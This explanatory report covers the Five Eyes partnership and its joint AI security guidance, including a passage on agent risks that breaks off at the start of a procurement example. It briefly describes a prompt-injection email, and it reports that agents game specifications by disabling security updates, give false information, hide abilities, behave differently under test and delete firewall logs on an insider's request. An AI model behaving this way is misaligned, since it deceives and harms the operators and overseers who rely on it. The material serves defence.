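# Allied intelligence partnerships and security standards for frontier AI

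## What are the allied intelligence partnerships, and what would a shared AI security standard be?

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It began as a pact on signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications and entering computer systems, and its members have since extended it to other kinds of intelligence and to the defence of computer networks. In recent years, their network defence agencies have also published joint advice on protecting AI systems and on attackers who use AI. The advice is not binding, and it is an open question whether the partnership could produce security requirements that developers of the most advanced models would have to meet. Much of the answer depends on what kind of body the Five Eyes is.

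### From a wartime habit to five members

American and British codebreakers worked together during the Second World War, and the US Army and Navy built separate ties with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the *UKUSA Agreement Release* from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. In September 1945 President Truman authorised his secretaries of war and the navy to continue this work with the British, and to "extend, modify or discontinue" it as American interests required. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) describes his memorandum, which the NSA released after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

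Britain and the United States signed the British–US Communication Intelligence Agreement on 5 March 1946. They updated and expanded it in 1955, when it became the UKUSA Agreement (NSA, 2021). Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to *International Partnerships* (2023), an inquiry report by the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which oversees the country's intelligence services. The membership has not changed since 1956.

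The core of the agreement is each party's promise to hand over its communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine". The Associated Press quoted those words in *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*, when Britain's National Archives opened the file in 2010. The promise covers raw intercepts, finished reports, and the methods behind them, such as codebreaking and the analysis of who is talking to whom. Either side may ask for exceptions, but both agreed to keep these to a minimum.

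Sharing has remained the default. Kim and Perlin recount that when NSA staff reviewed the exchange with Britain in 1993, they concluded that listing everything the two countries shared would take too many working hours, and proposed listing what they did not share. In 2021 the director of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, told the Intelligence and Security Committee that a presumption towards sharing still underpins the partnership. Members do withhold material for reasons of security or national sensitivity. According to a commentator quoted in The Cipher Brief, the habit of sharing is strongest in signals intelligence and cyber work, and weaker among the services that run human spies.

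### An arrangement between agencies

The Five Eyes intelligence partnership has an agreement, but *Five Eyes Are Better Than One*, a Hudson Institute commentary, points out that it has no official name, headquarters, charter or bureaucracy. By contrast, NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, has a founding treaty, a headquarters and a permanent staff.

The partnership rests on layers of documents. The main text, drafted in 1946, was so general that it hardly needed changing, and the detail went into appendices. By 1985, amending some of these required the agreement of the two countries' signals intelligence boards, while the directors of the NSA and GCHQ could change others between themselves. Below the appendices were memoranda, and below those were unwritten understandings. NSA reviewers noted in 1985 that much of the division of labour had grown out of personal contact, and their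 successors in 1993 could find no single document detailed enough to serve as the agreement. Kim and Perlin also quote David Lange, a former prime minister of New Zealand, who learned from a journalist's book how far his country had committed itself.

The five countries' intelligence watchdogs meet in their own forum, the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (2024). In its charter, they recognise that the intelligence agencies work together "under formal or informal agreements" and accept that what the watchdogs may tell one another can depend on what the agencies have agreed.

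The members' agency heads hold an annual conference, working groups settle priorities and investments, and staff from one country serve postings inside another's headquarters. But members make decisions by negotiation, and one that disagrees can stay out. The Intelligence and Security Committee calls the alliance a flexible construct that often operates in combinations of fewer than five. In April 2021, when the other four publicly condemned China's treatment of its Uighur minority, press reports noted that New Zealand had declined to sign. The chief of SIS, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the committee that the intelligence partnership carried on as before. One firm rule binds every member, though it gives none of them the power to issue orders. No partner may ask another to do what would be unlawful for either of them.

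Members of the Five Eyes have no formal power over one another, but they are not equal. Some have a good deal of leverage because others depend on them. GCHQ's director told the committee that Britain could not operate at all in some areas without the Americans, though he thought the Americans also depended on Britain. *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (Vucetic and Ben Jaffel, 2026) reports that Canada faced a threat of removal from the partnership in 2025 over its resistance to American tariffs. It also finds that day-to-day cooperation has held up, and credits the working relationships among staff.

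### The six agencies that sign

Within this structure, advice on AI comes from the cyber agencies, the national bodies that defend networks. The Five Eyes countries have six of them because the United States has two. All six signed *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a statement dated 22 June 2026.

| Country | Cyber agency | Place in government |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Civilian, within the Department of Homeland Security |
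| United States | National Security Agency (NSA), through its cyber security directorate | Itself a signals intelligence service, within the defence department |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK) | Part of GCHQ |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Part of the Communications Security Establishment |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) | Part of the Australian Signals Directorate |
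| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) | Part of the Government Communications Security Bureau |

CISA is the only one of the six agencies that is not part of a signals intelligence service. The other five belong to organisations that both spy on foreign networks and protect their own country's. The Australian Signals Directorate's motto is "Reveal their secrets, protect our own". The two missions use the same skills, and the best argument for taking security advice from intelligence agencies is that their spying informs their defensive work. People who break into foreign networks know which defences hinder them and which don't, and intercepted communications can reveal an attack while it is still being prepared.

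It also creates a conflict of interest. If a service finds a flaw in widely used software and tells the manufacturer, the fix protects everyone, including the foreign governments the service wants to watch. If it keeps the flaw secret to use in its own operations, its own citizens stay exposed, and a rival may find the same flaw. The same conflict would arise with AI, because a service that advises domestic developers on keeping intruders out also has an interest in collecting secrets from foreign ones.

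The defensive side is partly independent. The Intelligence and Security Committee found that NCSC-UK maintains its own foreign relationships, and that in some countries it deals with a different agency from the one GCHQ works with. Allies other than the United States also contribute expertise. GCHQ described its cyber security relationship with Canada as the deepest in the Five Eyes, and said that Britain had adopted Canadian methods for monitoring threats across government networks.

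### Who owns a shared secret

An agency that passes intelligence to an ally keeps ownership of it. The recipient may not disclose the information, or even that it received it, without the supplier's permission. British officials call this the control principle, and they call the ban on passing one partner's material to another the third-party rule. Together, these rules are commonly called originator control.

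It is meant to protect sources and to prevent an error that intelligence officers call circular reporting. If Canada gives the same report to Britain and the United States, and Britain forwards its copy to the United States without a label, an American analyst may mistake one source for two.

The wording of such rules rarely becomes public. An exception is the 1961 General Security Agreement between the United States and Britain, which the US State Department released to campaigners. In a letter setting out its terms, the recipient promises not to release classified information to a third government without approval, not to use it for any purpose but the one given, and to respect private rights such as patents and trade secrets. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) reproduces this version and a shorter, stricter one from an annex. Some governments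 treat their own oversight bodies as third parties under the rule, so a watchdog needs a foreign agency's consent to inspect what its own country's agency holds. Privacy International objects to this practice.

The 1961 agreement also covers classification, the system of labels such as Secret and Top Secret that determines who may read a document and how they must store it. Each government agreed to give the other's classified information protection "equivalent to or greater than" what the supplier requires. In effect, the two countries already have a shared security standard, but only for official information that a government has classified and shared through government channels. It doesn't cover a private company's AI model, because the model is not official information.

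No court enforces originator control between states, but a state that breaks it risks losing future intelligence. In 2010, over the foreign secretary's objections, the English Court of Appeal published seven short sub-paragraphs drawn from American intelligence about the treatment in custody of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident. The breach strained relations with Washington, and according to the Intelligence and Security Committee, only a promise of new legislation repaired them. To protect intelligence sharing, Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, which barred courts from ordering disclosures of that kind.

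The same rule limits what a cyber agency can tell the public or a company about AI. If Australian interception exposed a plot against an AI developer, NCSC-UK would need Australia's consent before citing the case in published advice or describing it to the developer. An agency may therefore give advice without the evidence behind it, and a reader outside government cannot tell whether a recommendation rests on a real attack or on general prudence.

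### The wider circles

There are also looser groups beyond the five. Lists that have circulated since Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the agency's files in 2013 describe a Nine Eyes, which adds Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and a Fourteen Eyes, which also adds Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The labels are not used consistently, as "9-Eyes" was also the name of a grouping within a military test network, with slightly different members. NATO collects little intelligence itself and depends on its members' assessments, while AUKUS is a separate security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany's foreign intelligence service has long had close ties with the NSA, as Vucetic and Ben Jaffel note. Newspapers most often propose Japan as a sixth member, but the Intelligence and Security Committee saw little prospect of enlargement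 and preferred cooperation with close allies case by case, under the label "Five Eyes-plus". All these partners can receive intelligence and join in publications, but none of them has the default sharing that came with UKUSA.

### What needs protecting

A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. For a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, this takes enormous amounts of computing, but copying the finished weights takes very little. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and can also train it further to remove the refusals and other safeguards its developer built in. Once the weights are stolen, the developer cannot revoke access to the model as it can by closing a customer's account.

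Weights are harder to lock away than most secrets because they have to be in use to be worth anything. Each cluster of machines that answers customers' questions must hold a working copy in memory. Thieves might come through the network, through a bribed employee or through a supplier with access to the data centre. (There is also a way to copy much of a model's ability without touching the weights, by training another model on its answers. Engineers call this distillation, and securing the file does nothing against it.)

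AI agents raise a different problem. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a company's database. The model proposes an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete, with little human intervention. If an agent sorts a firm's incoming email, an outsider can send a message containing the sentence "forward the latest contracts to this address". The model receives the owner's instructions and the outsider's text through the same channel, and may follow the outsider's. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to steal weights or guess a password, because the agent uses permissions its owner has granted. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, for example by deleting the wrong records.

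Different organisations have to deal with these two problems. Only a few companies, and the firms that run their data centres, hold frontier weights, so even strict rules against theft would apply to few organisations. Any organisation can install an agent, and much of the agent's safety depends on the permissions that organisation gives it. An "AI security standard" could address either problem without the other. The June 2026 statement was mainly about attackers using AI against ordinary networks, and it does not mention model weights or agents.

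### From warning to law

Official words about security come in very different strengths. Take one piece of advice, "isolate weight storage", and follow it upwards.

The lowest level of shared standard is a warning. The June 2026 statement is mostly a warning: the Five Eyes cyber security agencies told business leaders that frontier models would transform attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also listed five practical actions, the first of which includes isolating systems that don't need to be exposed, and conceded that none was new. Agencies might likewise warn boards that foreign states want to steal model weights. Such a warning would alert boards to the danger but contain no instruction specific enough to disobey.

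Guidance gives engineers steps to follow, such as keeping a model's weights in a separate, restricted environment, limiting who can reach it, and recording every access. This is useful, but a company that has built a sealed cluster of machines and one that has put a password on a folder can both claim to follow it.

A standard removes that freedom, since a standard is a set of requirements precise enough for someone to check. An invented example: no machine that stores a full copy of the weights accepts connections from the internet or the office network; two named people approve every export; outgoing traffic stays below a fixed limit; an independent team tries to break in once a year. An assessor can mark each item as passed or failed. Precision also exposes choices that the guidance could leave vague. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the limit on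 outgoing traffic were 32 kilobytes a second, copying the file would take about a year, which sounds excellent. But at perhaps 200 bytes of text per second for each user, the same limit would let the model serve only 160 people at once. The authors of the standard would have to decide whether "storage" includes the machines that answer customers, and if so, what protects those instead. (RAND, an American research institute, has approached the question from the other end, with security levels from SL1 to SL5 that sort protections by the strength of the attacker they should stop.)

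A procurement condition is a clause in a defence ministry's contracts that requires any supplier of AI models to pass the assessment. A developer that fails loses the sale. This approach doesn't require a new law, but it affects only companies that want the business. A supplier might also isolate the copy it runs for the ministry and leave its other copies unchanged.

A legislature can close that gap by requiring every developer above some threshold to meet the standard, whoever its customers are, and by giving a regulator power to inspect and fine. But a statute generally applies only within the country that passes it, so the five countries would each need their own statute or some other way to make the duty legally binding.

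Cyber agencies can take the first two steps with only the agreement of their co-signers. They can also help draft a standard, but someone must then carry out the assessments. Procurement and legislation belong to other parts of each government, and the Five Eyes has no body that could do that work instead. "Shared" can therefore mean several things. The five governments might adopt the same text. They might also accept one another's assessments, so that a developer that passed in Canada would not need to be assessed again in Australia. The most demanding version would give the text equal force everywhere, so that it could not be binding in one country but voluntary in another.

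UKUSA created a presumption that allies share signals intelligence, but no equivalent presumption covers access to commercial AI models. In June 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that it was "accessing frontier AI models" and working with their providers. Such access helps an agency understand what it is advising on, but it depends on the companies and on the government with authority over them. That same month, the US government cut off allied users' access to two models from the American developer Anthropic.

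## How do the agencies write joint guidance, and what have they said about AI?

Since November 2023, the Five Eyes cyber agencies have published a series of joint documents on AI security. The first were guidelines for organisations that build AI systems. Later documents addressed organisations that use them and, in June 2026, company boards. All of the documents are advisory, but other institutions turned one strand of the guidance into a formal European standard, which took two years.

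### One agency leads and the others add their names

A joint document normally has a lead agency. NCSC-UK, the British agency, led the 2023 guidelines and developed them with its American counterpart, CISA. *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, NCSC-UK's press release of 27 November 2023, named industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries as partners and announced that agencies from 17 other countries would "endorse and co-seal" the text. The agencies use "co-seal" to mean co-sign.

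The lead agency changes from one document to the next. When Australia led in January 2024, CISA (2024) headed its notice "CISA Joins ACSC-led Guidance". When CISA led in December 2025, Canada "joined", according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence*. Other documents make the lead less clear. A 2025 paper on AI data lists six agencies as authors, but NSA (2025) announced it as a release by its own Artificial Intelligence Security Center and described all six, including itself, as "co-sealing". An agency listed as an author may have drafted much of the text or only approved it.

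Companies also help write the guidance. Seventeen outside organisations contributed to the 2023 guidelines, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Contributors to the December 2025 guidance on industrial systems included BP and several sellers of security products, such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. The agencies need this help because the companies know their own systems better than any outsider. But a developer that helps write guidance for developers could also keep out recommendations it would find expensive to follow, and the acknowledgements don't show what each contributor argued for.

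The Five Eyes has no headquarters to publish from, so each agency publishes joint guidance in its own country, where readers get it from an authority they already deal with. NSA (2023) released the British-led guidelines as one of its own Cybersecurity Information Sheets. The Australian-led guide is dated 23 January 2024 on CISA's notice, the 24th on the Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024), and the 25th on the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Australia's cyber agency also hosts a translation of NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2024) into Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. The June 2026 statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies uses the American spelling "defense" on the NSA's website and "defence" in the copy the agencies posted in Canada.

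Much of the drafting process is not public. The other agencies presumably comment on drafts, since the announcements mention collaboration, but the published texts don't show which agency wrote which passage, what the others wanted to change, or whether anyone declined to sign. Canada is missing from the 2025 paper on AI data, and the NSA's announcement gives no reason. The cause could have been a disagreement or a missed deadline. It is also unclear what co-signing commits an agency to, such as whether the Chilean or Nigerian agency has to promote the guidelines at home. Lists of signatories also need checking, since the British press release left out Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which appears in the guidelines themselves.

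### Advice for organisations that build AI

NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* covers four stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The agencies wrote it in the second person, describing an organisation that already follows the advice ("You document the creation, operation, and life cycle management of any models"). The guidelines are mainly for "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

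The agencies' central idea is that AI providers should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. An AI product often combines one company's model with another's data and a third's software, and the end customer can rarely see enough of it to judge whether it is secure. Where a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell those users what risk they are accepting.

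Some of the advice to providers is specific. They should scan and isolate any model they import from elsewhere, because loading a model file can run hidden code. Before releasing a system, they should test its security, for example through red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They should give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. As soon as they finish training a model, they should compute and share a cryptographic hash of its files. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one number in the file changes the hash. A recipient who repeats the calculation and gets a different result knows that someone has altered the model or that the copy is faulty.

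The guidelines cover all machine learning, including the work of frontier developers, but the agencies aimed them primarily at providers that use a hosted model or reach one through an outside interface. A bank that builds a customer service tool on a rented model fits that description better than the company that trained the model. Nothing in the guidelines applies only above some level of capability. The agencies also conceded that not all of the advice would suit every organisation, so a developer can leave out a measure and still say that it follows the guidelines. The guidelines are only recommendations, although Alejandro Mayorkas, then US secretary of homeland security, called them "an historic agreement that developers must invest in".

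### Advice for organisations that use AI

The next four documents addressed users and operators. In *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2024, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote most of their advice as questions for an organisation to ask itself. Does it require staff to log in to AI systems with a method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key? Does it limit the number of accounts that can reach the training data? Does it watch for rapid, repetitive prompts, which can be a sign of automated attacks? The Australian Signals Directorate recommended the guide to medium-sized and large organisations. The guide noted that few regulations existed to ensure that AI systems were secure, so it told organisations to weigh the risks carefully.

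NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), published in April, expands on the deployment and operation parts of the 2023 guidelines. It is for organisations that run someone else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, and NSA had in mind owners of national security systems and defence companies. Under the guidance, these organisations should require the model's main developer to supply a threat model, an analysis of who might attack the system and how. They should also inspect an imported model in a separate, secure zone before putting it on the company network, and hire outside experts to try to break into the finished system before it goes live. The document also has a short passage on protecting model weights. The agencies excluded organisations that only use an AI system somebody else has deployed, including anyone who reaches a frontier model through its developer's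 website or app.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers the data that goes into a model. Models learn their behaviour from data, so an attacker who can alter the data can alter the behaviour, a technique called poisoning. The agencies listed ten practices against this and related risks. Organisations should record where each piece of data came from in a signed log that allows additions but no deletions or edits, and have whoever changes a dataset sign the new version. They should store data on devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, an American government standard for encryption modules. Compliance with this last practice is unusually easy to check because it relies on a precise, existing standard. The agencies were more tentative about suppliers, advising organisations to "strongly consider" demanding a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of data known to be compromised, which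 would not cover poisoning that nobody has discovered yet.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is a 25-page document for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, water plants and traffic systems. The document advises operators to set thresholds at which a plant stops relying on AI and goes back to its ordinary controls, and to keep engineers involved in critical decisions. It also advises them to send data out of the control network to the AI system, preferably by one-way transfer, so that the AI doesn't need a permanent connection into the plant that an intruder could also use. In one worked example, an AI system can read a plant's data and recommend when to stop a machine for maintenance, while a separate statistical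 check flags odd recommendations. The agencies state that "All actions taken under this document are voluntary".

In these documents, the agencies mostly make their demands of AI developers through the developers' customers. They advise buyers to ask whether a vendor has applied the 2023 guidelines, to require a threat model, and to consider insisting on a certificate about training data. A defence ministry awarding a large contract can probably get these things, but this pressure is likely to be weakest for small firms renting frontier models, which have little to bargain with and few other suppliers to turn to.

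### Who signed what

The table lists the signatories named in each document. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), a police force and domestic intelligence service, signed five of the six documents, although it is not one of the Five Eyes' cyber agencies. CERT NZ is New Zealand's computer emergency response team.

| Document | Lead | Other Five Eyes signatories | Signatories from elsewhere | Main readers |
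|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, November 2023 | NCSC-UK, with CISA | NSA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, NCSC-NZ | Chile, Czechia, Estonia (two bodies), France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan (two), Nigeria, Norway, Poland (two), Singapore, South Korea | Providers of AI systems |
| *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, January 2024 | ASD's ACSC | CISA, NSA, FBI, NCSC-UK, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, NCSC-NZ, CERT NZ | Germany, Israel, Japan (two), Norway, Singapore, Sweden | Organisations that use AI |
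| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, April 2024 | NSA | CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, NCSC-NZ, NCSC-UK | None | Organisations running another developer's model themselves |
| *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | NSA | CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ, NCSC-UK | None | Organisations that use AI, especially in defence, government and critical infrastructure |
| Principles for AI in operational technology, December 2025 | CISA, with ASD's ACSC | NSA, FBI, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, NCSC-NZ, NCSC-UK | Germany, Netherlands | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
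| Five Eyes cyber security agencies' statement, June 2026 | None named | CISA, NSA, ASD's ACSC, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, NCSC-NZ, NCSC-UK | None | Executives and boards |

Agencies from 18 countries signed the first of the six documents, and the later ones had signatories from 11, five, four, seven and five countries. "Five Eyes guidance" is a loose label for the series, since three of the documents include agencies from outside the partnership and one lacks a member. Germany is the only outside country that signed all three of those. Digital Watch's *Joint cybersecurity agencies publish guidance on secure adoption of agentic AI* reports that the six cyber agencies also published guidance on AI agents in May 2026.

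The documents show no clear rule for choosing partners. Only Five Eyes agencies signed the two that the NSA led. Both were written partly for owners of American national security systems, which may partly explain this. But the guidance on operational technology covers an equally sensitive subject, and Germany and the Netherlands signed it.

### What the agencies told executives in June 2026

The earlier documents list agencies as their authors, but the three-page statement of 22 June 2026 ends with the names of the six heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies. They wrote it for leaders of other organisations, and urged them to assess how ready they are, give their security chiefs authority and money, and stay involved as the threat changes.

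When someone discovers a flaw in a piece of software, the maker issues a fix, called a patch. Until an organisation installs the patch, an attacker who works out how to exploit the flaw can get in. The agencies reason that AI helps attackers do this faster, so organisations have to patch faster too. They also expect AI to reveal flaws that nobody knew about and for which no patch exists yet, so organisations need several layers of defence and a rehearsed plan for when one of them fails.

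The five practical actions follow from this. Leaders should disconnect systems that don't need outside access, patch faster, deal with old systems that no longer receive updates, restrict who can log in to critical systems, and test their response to a breach. The agencies also told leaders to use AI themselves to find vulnerabilities earlier, improve software and spot unusual behaviour on their networks.

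Security experts have been giving the same recommendations for decades, as Cybersecurity Dive observed and the agencies themselves acknowledged. Old advice can still be right, and the statement adds urgency. But urgency is hard to measure, because the agencies set no deadline for installing a patch and no limit on how long an unsupported system may stay in use. A company would have accelerated whether it cut its patching time from three months to two or from a week to a day.

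The agencies also gave little evidence for their prediction that frontier models would exceed "current industry expectations". They didn't name a model, describe a test or cite an attack. They may have had good grounds, such as their own experiments with advanced models or intelligence they couldn't publish because of originator control.

The statement contains nothing specific for the companies that make frontier models. The closest passages are a core principle that secure design and secure default settings "must become standard practice", which applies to AI developers as it does to every other software maker, and a closing appeal to leaders across industry, "including vendors". The agencies did not ask developers to test a model's hacking abilities before releasing it, give defenders access before attackers get it, report misuse, or improve their own security.

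The agencies predicted that a handful of companies' products would transform cyber attacks, but gave all their practical instructions to the organisations likely to be attacked. There is a case for leaving developers out, since the statement was for boards in general and a hospital can patch its systems this week whatever the AI companies decide. Patching also helps against attackers who use a freely downloadable model that no developer can withdraw. Still, the same six agencies had signed guidelines in 2023 that asked providers for security testing before release, and they could have repeated that request to frontier developers in a sentence.

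### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

The 2023 guidelines later contributed to a formal European standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body based in France, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, on 8 December 2025. The British technology trade association techUK, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, traces the standard to the guidelines by NCSC-UK and CISA and to the British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI.

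The British government published that code in January 2025 as a voluntary set of principles. ETSI completed a technical specification under the standard's present title on 15 April 2025. The specification has 13 main principles and 72 more detailed, trackable ones, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations then reviewed and voted on the text, and ETSI (2026) announced the finished European Standard on 14 January 2026. ETSI lists the 2023 guidelines as a reference for at least seven of the 13 principles, and one definition still refers to "the voluntary Code".

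ETSI made some of the agencies' advice compulsory when it turned that advice into a standard. In 2023 the agencies listed what a developer's documentation includes: the sources of training data, the system's intended scope and limitations, its guardrails, cryptographic hashes or signatures, how long to keep things, how often to review them, and how the system might fail. ETSI kept the list almost word for word but moved the hashes to a separate provision. Under its drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers *should* document the items on the list, but they *shall* release hashes for any model components they make available to others if they claim to meet the standard. This is narrower than the agencies' advice, which was to share hashes as soon as a model had been trained. ETSI also made part of another item compulsory: developers *shall* document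 how they obtained any public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The rest of the list remained a recommendation.

The ETSI standard also names the group responsible for most of its provisions. It distinguishes developers, system operators, data custodians (who control the data a system uses), end-users and other affected entities, whereas the 2023 guidelines refer mostly to a provider and a user. An assessor could check several of the provisions in an afternoon. For example, developers and operators must publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report a vulnerability, and developers must security-test every model they release to operators or users.

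Other requirements leave room for judgment. Operators must apply security controls, but may take account of cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". Where model weights could be confidential, developers must protect them in a "proportionate" way. Two assessors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same company. ETSI has a separate document, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate systems against the standard. The word "baseline" in the title is accurate, because the requirements are for AI systems generally and the standard sets no higher tier for frontier models.

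EN 304 223 requires action from national standards bodies, but not from AI companies. ETSI gave those bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the text and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's catalogue lists the standard as valid from 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published it on 6 January 2026. A European standard gains legal weight when the European Commission formally recognises it in support of a particular law, because companies that follow the standard can then presume that they comply with that law. The Estonian catalogue lists "None" under connected directives or regulations for EN 304 223.

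The British government and ETSI, a European standards body, turned security advice into the requirements of a standard without going through the Five Eyes. They drew on some work by the partnership's agencies, including an Australian introduction to AI and CISA's work on software inventories, which ETSI also cites. ETSI's deadline doesn't apply to the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, although a company or government anywhere can choose to use the text. In December 2025, CISA and its partners in turn directed operators of industrial systems to the British code and several ETSI documents, including the April 2025 specification.

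The process was also slow, taking just over two years from the publication of the guidelines to the adoption of the standard. That is respectable for a document that national bodies have to vote on. But in June 2026 the agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months, and a standard made at this speed would describe threats from several model generations earlier. Broad requirements such as testing before release can still be useful after such a delay, but a precise limit, such as how many questions a customer may ask a model in an hour, would probably need revising before it took effect.

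### Is anyone following the advice?

When the 2023 guidelines came out, Claire W of the NCSC's policy team invited readers, in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, to report how they had implemented them. She also wrote that NCSC-UK and CISA would review the text regularly. But the later guidance and the announcements that accompanied it contain no figures on uptake, such as how many developers share hashes of their models, how many buyers have obtained a threat model, or how many power stations have set a threshold for switching their AI off.

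The existing signs of activity do not show whether anyone follows the guidance. Translations and reposted copies show only that agencies distributed the text, and adoption in Estonia and Slovenia shows only that standards bodies published it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped develop the 2023 guidelines, so they have probably read them, but their contribution is not evidence that they follow the guidelines.

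The effect of voluntary guidance is hard to measure, partly because companies don't have to report whether they follow it, and partly because a company that already had good security would look the same as one that improved because of the guidelines. Government buyers could still collect some evidence easily. The NSA has told the owners of national security systems to require a threat model from developers and to consider requiring a certificate about training data. Those owners could count how many suppliers provided each document and how many refused.

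## Does the joint guidance on AI agents fit the problem?

On 1 May 2026, the six Five Eyes cyber agencies published their first guidance specifically about AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Australia probably led the work, since its agency is listed first of the six and its government holds the copyright. The guidance is 30 pages long, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing, *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). It is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or operates agents. Its advice about permissions is sound and often specific, but its main rule, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks, already didn't match practice when it was published.

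### What the agencies mean by an agent

The agencies define an agent in the usual way, as a model that acts through tools without continuous human intervention. Their description also includes outside sources of data, a memory and a planning process. They mostly mean agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots. A person normally sets the goal, such as "minimise downtime for this server", and the conditions that trigger the agent. The agent can then work towards a loosely worded objective and make long-term plans. Some agents can also create "sub-agents" to handle parts of a job.

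This definition depends on what the software does and sets no capability threshold. It covers both a program that books meeting rooms and one that can break into a well-defended network. The guidance therefore applies widely, but readers have to work out which recommendations matter for their agent.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies start with privilege, because an agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do. A calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings, when it only needs one person's, exposes all of them if something goes wrong. Agents also log in to other services with secret keys, and an attacker who steals a key can act as the agent.

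Design and configuration risks come from decisions people make before the agent starts work. One common mistake is to check an agent's permissions only once, at start-up. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent includes a scheduling component from another company, which nobody has reviewed thoroughly. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps using its stored permissions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

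The agencies' behaviour category covers the ways an agent can do something its owner didn't want, with or without an attacker. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates, because updates require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, and that an agent may behave differently when tested. People can also exploit an agent's obedience. In another of the agencies' examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and, while it is at it, "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

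Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent may invent a fact and pass it to a second, which treats it as true. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under almost the same name as a real one. They can also give it a persuasive description, which makes models more likely to pick it.

The last class, accountability, is about working out what happened afterwards. When several agents share a decision, it can be hard to tell which one made the mistake. The same prompt can lead to different actions at different times, and the logs can be so long and repetitive that the important line is hard to find.

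These classes overlap a good deal, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a way of sorting incidents. For example, an agent with too many permissions that is tricked by a malicious email and leaves a confusing log belongs in at least three of them.

### More than a hundred recommendations

The agencies arrange their advice by stage and state who each part is mainly for. The four stages contain more than 100 recommendations.

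At the design stage, developers should give every agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of approved agents, and build in points where a person can approve, interrupt or reverse an agent's actions. During development, they should test the agent by attacking it, filter its inputs, restrict it to approved tools, and make it possible to roll back to an earlier version.

Organisations deploying an agent should begin with limited access and widen it gradually. They should separate high-risk agents from other systems, and set agents to stop and ask a person when uncertain. Once the agent is running, operators should watch its tool calls and internal reasoning as well as its answers, recheck its authority at every request, and require human approval for actions that could do serious harm.

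Much of this is ordinary security practice, as the agencies acknowledge. They advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, on the grounds that AI systems run on the same hardware and networks as everything else.

### How the procurement agent goes wrong

In the agencies' most detailed example, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. Several ordinary shortcuts together lead to a fraud, and the guidance includes a control for each step elsewhere in the document.

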